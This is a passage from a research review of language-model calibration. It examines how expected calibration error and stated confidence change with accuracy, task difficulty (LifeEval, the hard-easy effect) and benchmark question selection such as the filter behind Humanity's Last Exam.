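ECE is higher on GSM8K than on MATH for the first three confidence measures, but slightly lower for verbalized confidence. The difference is 13 points for sampled answers and only 2 points for verbalized confidence, which hardly changes between the datasets.

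Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, found a reversal without any balancing. They tested knowledge of 7,731 facts by putting each possible answer into a sentence, such as one about where a person died, and calculating how likely the sentence was under the model. They then applied a softmax over the options to get the confidence. They measured calibration with adaptive calibration error, a version of ECE with the same number of answers in each bin. More accurate models had lower calibration error, which Kissling and colleagues attribute mainly to the higher accuracy.

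They also rephrased every sentence in five ways and combined the results into two measures of confidence. The first averages the chosen answer's probability over the phrasings, using zero for any phrasing that favours another answer. The second uses entropy, so it depends on how evenly the phrasings split between answers. Both measures rate the same answers. The table gives the calibration error, in points, for four sizes of Gemma 3.

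| Parameters | Single phrasing | Average over five phrasings | Entropy across five phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 39.5 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| 1 billion | 35.0 | 9.2 | 19.8 |
| 4 billion | 26.7 | 5.3 | 33.8 |
| 12 billion | 19.3 | 5.3 | 43.6 |

As the model grows, the error with a single phrasing halves, while the entropy-based error more than triples. Both trends, one downward and one upward, appeared in all five families of text-generating models tested. The entropy measure gives a confidence of 1 whenever all five phrasings lead to the same answer, even if the model was unsure each time. Larger models probably answer more consistently across phrasings, so this confidence would rise faster than their accuracy.

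Calibration also improved when Kissling and colleagues offered more answer options. The model scores each sentence separately, so an extra wrong option can turn a right answer into a wrong one but never the reverse. Accuracy must therefore have stayed the same or fallen. Calibration could still improve if confidence fell too, because the softmax spreads the same total probability over more options.

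Confidence based on token probabilities can fall on a hard benchmark when stated confidence does not. On MMLU-Pro, the models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* had accuracies of 16 to 29%. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their token-based confidence on the same questions. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, ECE was 78.3 points with stated confidence and 49.7 with token probabilities. The lower figure implies a mean token-based confidence of at most 65%, but the model was still very overconfident. On easier benchmarks, neither measure was consistently better calibrated, so a researcher who used stated confidence would find a steeper rise in ECE from easy to hard data than one who used token probabilities.

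### Comparing the studies

Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, also compared calibration across benchmarks, using three Qwen3 and two Llama models. They derived confidence from the entropy of the tokens each model generated. Average ECE was 0.110 on GSM8K, 0.215 on MMLU, 0.359 on a subset of MATH, 0.459 on the programming test HumanEval, and 0.571 and 0.632 on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition. These values depend partly on how the researchers converted entropy, which isn't a probability of being right, into confidence.

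ECE also differed widely between model families, averaging 0.275 for Qwen3 and 0.565 for Llama, but correlated only weakly with the number of parameters (−0.25). Zhao and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. But the Llama models were also less accurate, so some of the gap may come from accuracy.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, show that higher accuracy can accompany either lower or higher calibration error, depending on what changes between two measurements. They tested the base model LLaMA-30B on eight datasets with up to eight worked examples in the prompt, taking confidence from token probabilities. With four examples, datasets with higher accuracy tended to have lower ECE (correlation −0.58). But going from no examples to one raised accuracy on all eight datasets and raised ECE on six. On OpenBook QA, a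 set of science questions, the first example raised accuracy from 38.6% to 56.1%, but it raised confidence even more, so ECE rose from 3.6 to 23.1 points.

The following table compares the direction of the relationship in these studies. A negative sign means that ECE is higher where accuracy is lower.

| Study | Models | Confidence | Points compared | What varies | Sign or correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
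| Mei and colleagues | 4 reasoning models | Verbalized | 5 per model | Benchmark | −0.69 to −1 |
| Shen | 11 small instruction-tuned models | Verbalized | 22 | Model and benchmark | −0.98 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5 open-weight models | Token entropy | 6 averages from 30 pairs | Benchmark | Negative |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA-30B, four examples | Token probability | 8 | Benchmark | −0.58 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA-30B | Token probability | 8 changes | No example or one | Positive in 6 of 8 |
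| *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* | 8 pairs of models | Three kinds, averaged | 40 | Model | −0.67 |
| Kissling and colleagues | Text-generating and masked models | Sentence likelihood | 1 per model | Model | Negative |
| Li and colleagues | 9 small instruction-tuned models | Attention chain, balanced samples | 27 | Model | +0.76 |

Every comparison in the table that varies the benchmark is negative. This is reasonable evidence for the weakest form of the hypothesis, at least for models trained further after pretraining. The evidence is weaker than the number of points suggests, because the studies reuse the same few model families and benchmarks. The pattern also doesn't hold for all base models, since Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across BIG-Bench tasks.

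Comparisons between models are less consistent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* found that more accurate models tended to be better calibrated, though the correlation was far from perfect. *MVC-Bench* (2026), which tested medical models that read images and text, found that the correlation between accuracy and calibration was positive in some cases and negative in others, depending on the underlying model and the calibration method.

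ffrench-Constant (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which were impossible to answer from any available knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its chance of being right. A model with confidence that suits the questions it can answer may still state far too much on questions that nobody can.

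## What happens to confidence when only the difficulty changes?

One way to isolate difficulty is to make the same task harder and measure how confidence changes. Confidence usually falls, but by less than accuracy. Calibration error therefore grows on the harder versions of the task, and the same weak response makes models underconfident on the easier ones. The size of the effect varies so much between models that low accuracy alone can't explain it.

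### The hard-easy effect in people

Psychologists found this pattern in people long before anyone looked for it in language models. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) summarizes the best-known experiments, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff did not publish until 1977. People chose between two answers to a question, then gave a probability from 50% to 100% that they had chosen correctly. The most knowledgeable people were substantially underconfident on the easiest questions, and the least knowledgeable were substantially overconfident on the hardest, a combination called the hard-easy effect.

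People lowered their confidence on harder material, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. Across 16 experiments, mean confidence had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy but varied less than half as much. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The response scale accounts for a little of this difference, because it didn't allow probabilities below 50%.

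Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had sorted questions into easy and hard by how many people got them right, which could create a false pattern. A question can land in the hard group partly because the people tested happened to make mistakes on it. They therefore gave 50 hard questions to 48 new people and 50 easy ones to 45 others. The results were essentially the same as before, so chance errors by the original group don't explain the effect.

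They also asked whether expertise improves calibration when difficulty is equal. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. Their accuracy was 76% on both sets, and their calibration was the same too. In people, at least, accuracy seems to matter more for calibration than familiarity with the subject.

A few older experiments changed the difficulty directly by adding noise to spoken messages, and their results were less consistent. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe one in which the average calibration curve of three listeners stayed the same at every noise level. But when the experimenters separated easy words from difficult ones, listeners were right more often at a given level of confidence if the word was easy or the noise was low. In a similar experiment, changing the noise affected the calibration of two listeners but not of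 a third.

### How a weak response to difficulty produces the effect

Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, and $c$ the average confidence on questions with that chance. Suppose that confidence follows the chance of being right along a straight line:

$$c = m + b\,(p - m).$$

Here $b$ is the change in confidence per point of accuracy, the quantity calculated earlier for T5, and $m$ is the level at which confidence and accuracy agree. Subtracting $p$ from both sides gives the overconfidence:

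$$c - p = (1-b)(m-p).$$

If $b$ is 1, overconfidence is zero at every level of difficulty. If $b$ is 0, confidence never changes. For any value in between, the model is overconfident on questions where $p$ is below $m$ and underconfident where $p$ is above $m$, which is the hard-easy effect.

If $b = 0.5$ and $m = 0.7$, the model is underconfident by 10 points on questions it gets right 90% of the time, calibrated at 70%, and overconfident by 20 points at 30%. Making the task harder therefore improves calibration until accuracy falls to 70%, then worsens it. Researchers would conclude that difficulty improves or worsens calibration depending on whether they tested only above or only below 70% accuracy.

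The formula describes the effect without explaining why $b$ is below 1. A model may be unable to tell hard questions from easy ones, or it may recognize a hard question and still report its usual confidence. Random error can produce the same pattern.

### What random error does at both ends of the scale

Psychologists who sorted judgments by the true probability generally found underconfidence, while those who sorted them by stated confidence generally found overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that one set of judgments can produce both of these seemingly contradictory findings if people have well-calibrated beliefs but make random errors when they report them.

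In an invented example, a model answers equal numbers of questions that it has a 50%, 70% and 90% chance of getting right. Half the time it reports the correct chance. Otherwise it reports one of the other two values, with equal probability.

| | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence on questions with this chance of being right | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Accuracy of answers given with this confidence | 65% | 70% | 75% |

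Confidence is 15 points too high on the hard questions and 15 points too low on the easy ones, which is a hard-easy effect. When the same answers are grouped by confidence instead, as in a reliability diagram, confidence is 15 points too high in the top bin and 15 points too low in the bottom one. Mean confidence equals overall accuracy, but ECE is 10 points.

The errors fall at the ends of the scale because a slip from the highest value can only go down and a slip from the lowest can only go up. This matters for the claim that hard data damages calibration most in the top and bottom bins. Suppose the slips stay the same but the dataset becomes harder, so that 60% of the questions have a 50% chance of being answered correctly, 30% have a 70% chance and 10% have a 90% chance. Accuracy falls from 70% to 60% and ECE rises from 10 to 12.5 points. The gap in the top bin grows from 15 to 27 points,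 but the gap in the bottom bin shrinks from 15 to 6. Random error of this kind would therefore support the claim only for the top bin and contradict it for the bottom bin.

Some psychologists concluded that much of the hard-easy effect is a statistical artifact. They pointed to random error and unrepresentative selections of questions. The arithmetic link between accuracy and overconfidence also supported their view. Even a perfectly calibrated person can look overconfident on the hard part of a mixed test if a researcher picks out that part afterwards. Others disagreed, and *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) critiques the argument by Erev and colleagues. Random error can produce the pattern, but this doesn't show that it did so in any particular experiment.

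The miscalibration is real whatever its source. If it comes from noise, however, low accuracy isn't the cause, and averaging several confidence ratings for the same answer should reduce it.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues tested eleven language models for the hard-easy effect, following a preregistered plan. They classed five as reasoning models and six as chat models. Each model stated its confidence as a number, and on multiple-choice questions it gave a probability for every option.

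The six sets were SciQ (science questions), SAT-EN (reading comprehension from a college entrance exam), BoolQ (true-or-false questions), LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam), HaluEval (answers to check for errors) and LifeEval (the paper's own test). The averages below combine the individual results of the eleven models.

| Question set | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) | ECE (points) |
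|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| SAT-EN | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12.4 | 14.8 |
| BoolQ | 82.0 | 92.4 | 10.5 | 11.3 |
| LSAT-AR | 58.6 | 84.0 | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| LifeEval | 53.4 | 60.6 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| HaluEval | 52.1 | 68.9 | 16.8 | 18.0 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. ECE followed accuracy much less closely. It was higher on SAT-EN (94% accuracy) than on LifeEval (53%). The HaluEval figure of 52.1% is the share of correct answers among those the researchers supplied, because the models didn't choose the answers themselves.

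Contrary to the usual pattern, OpenAI's o3 was better calibrated on the datasets where it was less accurate. Its ECE was 2 to 4 points on HaluEval, LifeEval and BoolQ, where its accuracy was lowest, and 15 to 22 points on the other three, where its accuracy exceeded 96%. On SAT-EN, for example, its accuracy was 97.7% and its mean confidence was 75.6%. Han and colleagues found the same combination of high accuracy and high calibration error for o3 on GSM8K.

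On LSAT-AR, four of the models were right at least 95% of the time, while the other seven scored between 29% and 45%. ECE was 1 to 15 points for the accurate four and 32 to 57 points for the rest. All the models answered the same questions, so a fixed property of the puzzles can't explain the difference in ECE. But the seven models differ from the four in many ways besides accuracy, and the comparison covers only 86 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only those for which every model gave a usable response.

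LifeEval was the attempt to separate difficulty from the other differences between question sets.

### Making one question harder

In LifeEval, described earlier, a model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and the age they have already reached. Narrowing the window around the guess from 20 years to 1 makes the task harder.

There is no need to wait for anyone to die, because the life tables of the US Social Security Administration give the probability that each guess is right. For a person of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ years with a window of $r$ years on either side succeeds with probability

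$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s).$$

Here $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that the person lives from age $a$ to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance of dying at age $i$ after reaching it. This calculation gives the exact chance of success for each guess, so luck in individual outcomes doesn't distort the results.

The tables also give the highest probability that any guess could achieve. Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus this maximum. Difficulty therefore doesn't depend on what any model answered, so a question isn't called hard just because a model happened to get it wrong.

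With the 1-year window, the hardest level, mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance of being right was 9.6%, so the models were overconfident by about 25 points. With the 20-year window, the easiest level, mean confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points.

Michael and colleagues don't fit the straight-line formula above, but the two end levels are enough to calculate its constants:

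$$b = \frac{80.5 - 34.2}{92.0 - 9.6} \approx 0.56, \qquad m \approx 66\%.$$

On average, confidence fell by 0.56 points for every point of accuracy lost. If this relationship is linear, the models would be calibrated on questions they get right about 66% of the time, and the average model's calibration error would shrink as accuracy fell from 92% to 66% and grow only after that. Two data points can't show whether the relationship is linear.

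The models differ greatly, which the average doesn't show. For each model, Michael and colleagues calculated how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as fast as accuracy and 1 if confidence doesn't fall at all. If a model's guesses stay close to the best possible ones, the slope is about $1 - b$. The last column repeats the calculation using only answers in which the model showed no sign of knowing the life tables, with the number of such answers in brackets.

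| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE (points) | Slope | Slope without table knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4 | 57.2 | 3.1 | 0.053 | 0.053 (45) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8 | 53.4 | 2.5 | 0.092 | 0.080 (35) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5 | 53.1 | 4.0 | 0.180 | 0.177 (692) |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2 | 54.1 | 2.9 | 0.189 | 0.412 (36) |
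| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0 | 49.8 | 6.3 | 0.327 | 0.264 (483) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8 | 63.6 | 9.8 | 0.192 | 0.238 (261) |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5 | 59.8 | 8.5 | 0.604 | 0.598 (706) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3 | 63.7 | 12.4 | 0.782 | 0.768 (709) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5 | 72.0 | 18.5 | 0.874 | 0.875 (238) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4 | 59.9 | 14.2 | 0.941 | 0.896 (252) |
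| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0 | 79.8 | 26.7 | 0.996 | 0.990 (731) |

The slope averaged 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models, but their accuracy was similar, at 54.2% and 52.8%. No model could have scored above 56.8%, the average of the highest achievable probabilities, so nearly all of them were guessing close to the best possible age. Yet Claude Haiku 3's ECE was more than ten times Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This is strong evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration error.

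Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence almost regardless of the window, so it was extremely overconfident with the narrowest window and underconfident with the widest. This pattern isn't visible in its ECE of 26.7 points, which equals its mean overconfidence. The two can be equal only if no bin is underconfident overall. Answers about narrow and wide windows got the same confidence and so fell into the same bins, where the underconfident answers offset part of the error in the others. To detect a hard-easy effect, a researcher has to group answers by difficulty as well as by confidence.

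The contrast between reasoning and chat models could come from differences in size, age or training rather than from reasoning itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified here as a chat model, had a slope similar to those of the reasoning models. A proper test of whether reasoning improves calibration would compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

Knowledge of the life tables is another possible explanation. An automated judge found strong evidence that models used specific values from the tables in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, 71.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50.1% of o3's. A model that has memorized the tables can use them to estimate how likely its guess is to be right. This is a legitimate way to be calibrated, but it doesn't carry over to other tasks. After removing all answers with any sign of such knowledge, the average slopes were 0.197 and 0.728. But only 35 to 45 answers remained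 for each of those three models, and o3's slope more than doubled. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had 692 answers remaining and a slope of 0.177, provides better evidence that a model can respond well to difficulty without the tables.

### What LifeEval can and can't show about cause

LifeEval gives stronger evidence than any comparison of benchmarks that difficulty affects calibration. The experimenters chose the width of the window, so differences in subject or question source can't explain why overconfidence rises as the window narrows. For most chat models, a harder version of the same question produces more overconfidence. Low accuracy alone isn't enough to cause miscalibration, however, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 stayed within a few points of perfect calibration overall despite the same fall in the chance of success.

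LifeEval's difficulty is also unusual because the prompt states the width of the window, which indicates how hard the question is. The low success rate comes from the unpredictability of death rather than from gaps in knowledge that better training could fill. On an exam question, a model has to detect without help from the prompt that it lacks a fact or has made a mistake. A model that adjusts its confidence too little when the prompt indicates the difficulty may well adjust it even less when the prompt does not.

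### Confidence that barely follows exam difficulty

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check of how confidence changes with difficulty. It tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at three levels, with high school and college questions from MMLU and expert questions from GPQA. In the ordinary version of the test, the model answered a question and stated its confidence in the same response.

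School level was a poor guide to how difficult questions were for the models. Llama 3 answered 90% of college biology questions correctly, but only 60% of high school physics questions. Its ECE was 1.4 points on the college questions and 28.4 on the high school ones, so calibration error tracked accuracy rather than school level.

Adding accuracy and ECE again gives an estimate of mean confidence. For Llama 3, this estimate stays between 81% and 92% across the nine combinations of subject and level, while accuracy ranges from 31% to 90%. A straight line through the nine points has a slope of about 0.18, which is a rough estimate of $b$. The same method gives 0.12 for Claude 3 and 0.23 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's slope on LifeEval implies a $b$ of about 0.4, so its confidence responded more to difficulty when the prompt made it visible, although the two studies used different prompts.

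Xu and colleagues then showed the model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, and used a separate prompt to ask for the answers. The table averages their results over the three subjects. The accuracy figures come from the ordinary version, and using the separate prompt changed these averages by less than three points.

| Model | Level | Accuracy (%) | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, confidence asked separately |
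|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | High school | 72.3 | 17.1 | 14.0 |
| | College | 66.3 | 21.4 | 12.7 |
| | Expert | 40.0 | 42.5 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | High school | 66.0 | 24.7 | 15.9 |
| | College | 64.4 | 25.7 | 9.4 |
| | Expert | 36.1 | 49.1 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o | High school | 81.9 | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| | College | 73.9 | 20.1 | 13.9 |
| | Expert | 49.0 | 37.3 | 15.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, ECE was 24 to 26 points higher on expert questions than on high school ones for all three models. When Xu and colleagues asked for confidence separately, the difference was less than 6 points, and for Claude 3 it nearly vanished. The expert questions were just as hard either way, so most of the extra calibration error depended on how the researchers obtained the confidence.

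The separate prompt made only GPT-4o's confidence clearly more sensitive to difficulty. For Llama 3 and Claude 3, it mainly lowered confidence on easy and hard questions alike, which is equivalent to lowering $m$ in the formula and isn't evidence that the models had learned to recognize hard questions. This reduced overconfidence on expert questions but made the models underconfident on easy ones. On college biology, ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points for Llama 3 and from 4.2 to 17.1 for Claude 3. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's mean confidence similarly fell from 87% to 25% while its accuracy rose from 31% to 36%, so it went from 56 points of overconfidence to 11 points of underconfidence.

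Part of the improvement could also come from asking about ten questions at once, since an estimate for a group can be accurate without identifying any wrong answer. Xu and colleagues also tested a version in which the models answered ten questions and estimated their score in the same response. In that version, average ECE on expert questions was 28 points for GPT-4o, about halfway between the other two versions, but 39 for Llama 3 and 50 for Claude 3. For Llama 3 and Claude 3, most or all of the improvement came from asking for the estimate separately from the answers.

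Xu and colleagues report that their method cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4% compared with the ordinary prompt, but this headline figure is too high. GPT-4o's nine ECE values average 23.2 with the ordinary prompt and 13.2 with their method, a fall of 43%. Xu and colleagues appear to have swapped the overall averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 in the results, and 58.4% is the figure for Claude 3.

Xu and colleagues also compared the models with people from an earlier psychological study and found that the models' confidence responded less to difficulty. This comparison is only approximate because the people had answered different questions. The study provides stronger causal evidence about prompting than about difficulty. The researchers changed the prompt while keeping the questions the same, but they took the expert questions from a different benchmark with different authors.

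### Lowering accuracy with an irrelevant passage

Another way to lower accuracy is to add distracting text to a problem without changing the problem itself. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had two versions, one with an economically irrelevant passage and one without. The passage, typically about 37 words long, looked relevant but changed neither the correct answer nor the method of finding it. Every model answered each version five times, both with and without a request to explain the answer.

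Without the passage, the models were right 58.7% of the time. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, with drops in 37 of the 38 models. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode.

In separate prompts, the models also rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings mainly separated the hardest problems from the rest. Without the passage, accuracy was about 67% in each of the two groups rated easiest, 59% in the next group and 38% in the group rated hardest. The passage lowered accuracy most on the problems rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those rated hardest.

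That contrast arises partly because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when the passage appears. Models never solved the problem in 42.3% of the model-problem combinations in the hardest group, compared with 14.2% in the easiest. When Akimitsu left these combinations out, the link between rated difficulty and damage became weaker and only marginally significant. Among combinations where the model solved the problem at least half the time, the link was about half its original size and no longer statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that low difficulty ratings offered no protection than that they made the damage worse.

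The models also rated problems 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale with the passage than without it, although the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Akimitsu interprets this as the passage moving confidence in the wrong direction, but a difficulty rating isn't a probability of being right. A model may rate a problem as easy and still assign a low probability to its own answer, and calibration error can't be calculated from these ratings.

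The repeated answers come closer to a measure of confidence. Akimitsu scored how rarely a model changed its answer over the five attempts. Adding the passage barely changed the average score, which went from 0.860 to 0.867 when the models were not asked to explain, and from 0.878 to 0.869 when they were. Models that reason by default changed their answers slightly more often with the passage, while those with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent despite making more mistakes. Sampling-based confidence, which relies on the same kind of agreement, would probably have stayed about as high while accuracy fell by 12 points. However, answers may vary more in normal use, because Akimitsu used the setting that minimizes random variation.

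## Do hard benchmarks look worse because of how their questions were chosen?

Hard benchmarks look worse partly because of how their questions were chosen. If benchmark makers keep only the questions that certain models got wrong, those models will have low accuracy on the benchmark, but nothing makes their confidence fall to match. Other models are affected to a lesser degree because they tend to fail on the same questions. Wrong answer keys add to the effect because correct answers get marked wrong. But models with almost the same accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam can have very different calibration errors, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

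### How selection makes a calibrated model look miscalibrated

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, with 70% confidence in every answer.

| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 140 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 90% | 70% | 0.2 |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 50% | 70% | 0.2 |
| Those it got wrong | 60 | 0 | 0% | 70% | 0.7 |

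The model is perfectly calibrated over all 200 questions because its underconfidence on the easy half cancels its overconfidence on the hard half. It can't tell hard questions from easy ones, and testing it on the hard half alone reveals this existing fault.

Keeping only the questions a model got wrong produces calibration error even if the model was calibrated on the full set. If this model had assigned 90% confidence to the easy questions and 50% to the hard ones, its confidence would have matched its accuracy in each half. Its mean confidence on the 60 mistakes would still be 57%, while its accuracy on them would be zero.

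The result is different if the model answers those 60 questions again and its new errors are independent of the old ones. It would get about 9 of the 10 easy questions and 25 of the 50 hard ones right, for an accuracy of 57%. The model that distinguishes easy from hard is then calibrated again, while the one that always gives 70% confidence is overconfident by 13 points. Real models fall between these two cases because they repeat many of their mistakes.

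### What other models inherit

Now give the 60 questions to a second model, with an overall error rate of $e$ and a constant confidence of $1-e$, so that it is calibrated on the full set. If it gets a share $s$ of the selected questions wrong, its overconfidence there is

$$(1-e) - (1-s) = s - e.$$

The second model is therefore affected only to the extent that it fails on the selected questions more often than usual. With a usual error rate of 30%, it stays calibrated if its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. If the same half of the questions is hard for both models but their errors are otherwise independent, $s$ is 43% and the second model is overconfident by 13 points. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it is overconfident by 70 points.

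The effect also depends on the selection rule. The next table compares four rules on the same 200 questions, assuming the models are equally good and their errors are independent within each half.

| Questions kept | Easy | Hard | Accuracy of a new model | Overconfidence at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 100 | 70% | 0 |
| One answer was wrong | 10 | 50 | 57% | 13 |
| At least one of four answers was wrong | 34 | 94 | 61% | 9 |
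| All six answers were wrong | 0 | 1.6 | 50% | 20 |

The last rule keeps almost only the hardest available questions. A real pool contains questions that models answer correctly far less than 50% of the time, so the rule's effect can be much larger there.

There is some evidence that images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the image model CLIP to measure how far each ImageNet photograph lies from typical examples of its labelled class. A separate network, ResNet34, misclassified close to 90% of the 500 photographs ranked hardest by this measure. However, the distance also rose when the researchers deliberately corrupted labels, so a search for hard examples will also pick up mislabelled ones.

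### HellaSWAG and SimpleQA

HellaSWAG selected its wrong answers rather than its questions. A language model wrote false endings to each passage, and HellaSWAG repeatedly replaced those that a BERT model could easily recognize as false. Although this filter targeted BERT, BERT was better calibrated on the resulting dataset than DA, an older model with about the same accuracy.

SimpleQA uses the mildest filter in the table. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how human trainers wrote each question and then looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. The trainers could keep the question if at least one answer was wrong. The researchers later replaced one of the four models with the weaker GPT-3.5 to include somewhat easier questions.

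The questions were selected to be hard for OpenAI's models, so Wei and colleagues checked whether they were also hard for Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, so the questions were hard for Claude too. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, and GPT-4o only 1%. On the questions they attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. The selection may have affected Claude less, or Claude may have declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong.

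All the models that Wei and colleagues plotted overstated their confidence on SimpleQA. The researchers also asked each question 100 times, and the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer roughly matched its accuracy. Both tests used the same questions, so question selection alone can't explain why o1-preview's stated confidence was too high.

### The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has a much stricter filter. Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it contained no image. Every model had to get a free-form question wrong, but one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed, and human review eventually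 reduced these to 2,500.

The benchmark asks models to state a confidence from 0% to 100% and reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error,

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

With the same bins, this is never smaller than ECE. The scores at launch are below, in percent. The last two models can't read images, so they answered only the text questions.

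| Model | Part of the filter | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 | 89 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 82 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4 | 80 |

Grok 2 was not used to filter the questions but scored about as badly as the models that were, so the filtering seems to have lowered its score by nearly as much as theirs. The models used for filtering scored above zero because their answers vary between attempts and some guesses are correct.

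Phan and colleagues interpret the high calibration errors as a sign that models fail to recognize when they can't answer a question. The scores don't establish this, because a model calibrated on all the questions contributors tried would still look overconfident on the ones that passed the filter. A better test would be to compare the filter models' confidence with their accuracy on all 70,000 attempts.

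The published counts suggest that o1 was overconfident before any selection. About 19% of attempts passed the filter, and o1 had to fail on nearly all of those, so its accuracy on the whole pool can't have been much above 81%. Its mean confidence on HLE was 93%. If it was at least as confident on the questions that the filter rejected, it was overconfident by roughly 12 points across the pool. This is a lower limit, since o1 must also have failed on some questions that other models answered.

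### Did the error fall as accuracy rose?

It did. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists these results from Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, as of February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |

In late November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. Claude Fable 5 had a similar accuracy, 55.5%, in Artificial Analysis' August results for the same benchmark.

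The leaderboard gives accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. The correlation between the two is −0.83, and in a linear fit, calibration error falls by 1.02 points for each additional point of accuracy. We would expect a slope of about −1 if newer models answered more questions correctly but stated about the same confidence as older ones. The fitted calibration error at zero accuracy is 84%, so the typical model behaves roughly as if its confidence were always 84%.

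Individual models can be far from this line. Two have accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. Among the 11 models above 30% accuracy, the correlation is −0.40, which is weak evidence of a relationship with so few models.

Further rounds of question selection can also raise calibration error again. The Center for AI Safety, the benchmark's other creator, maintains an updated version called HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 it replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If models are as confident on the new questions as they were on the old ones, their calibration error will rise even though the models haven't changed.

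### Lower confidence without better judgment

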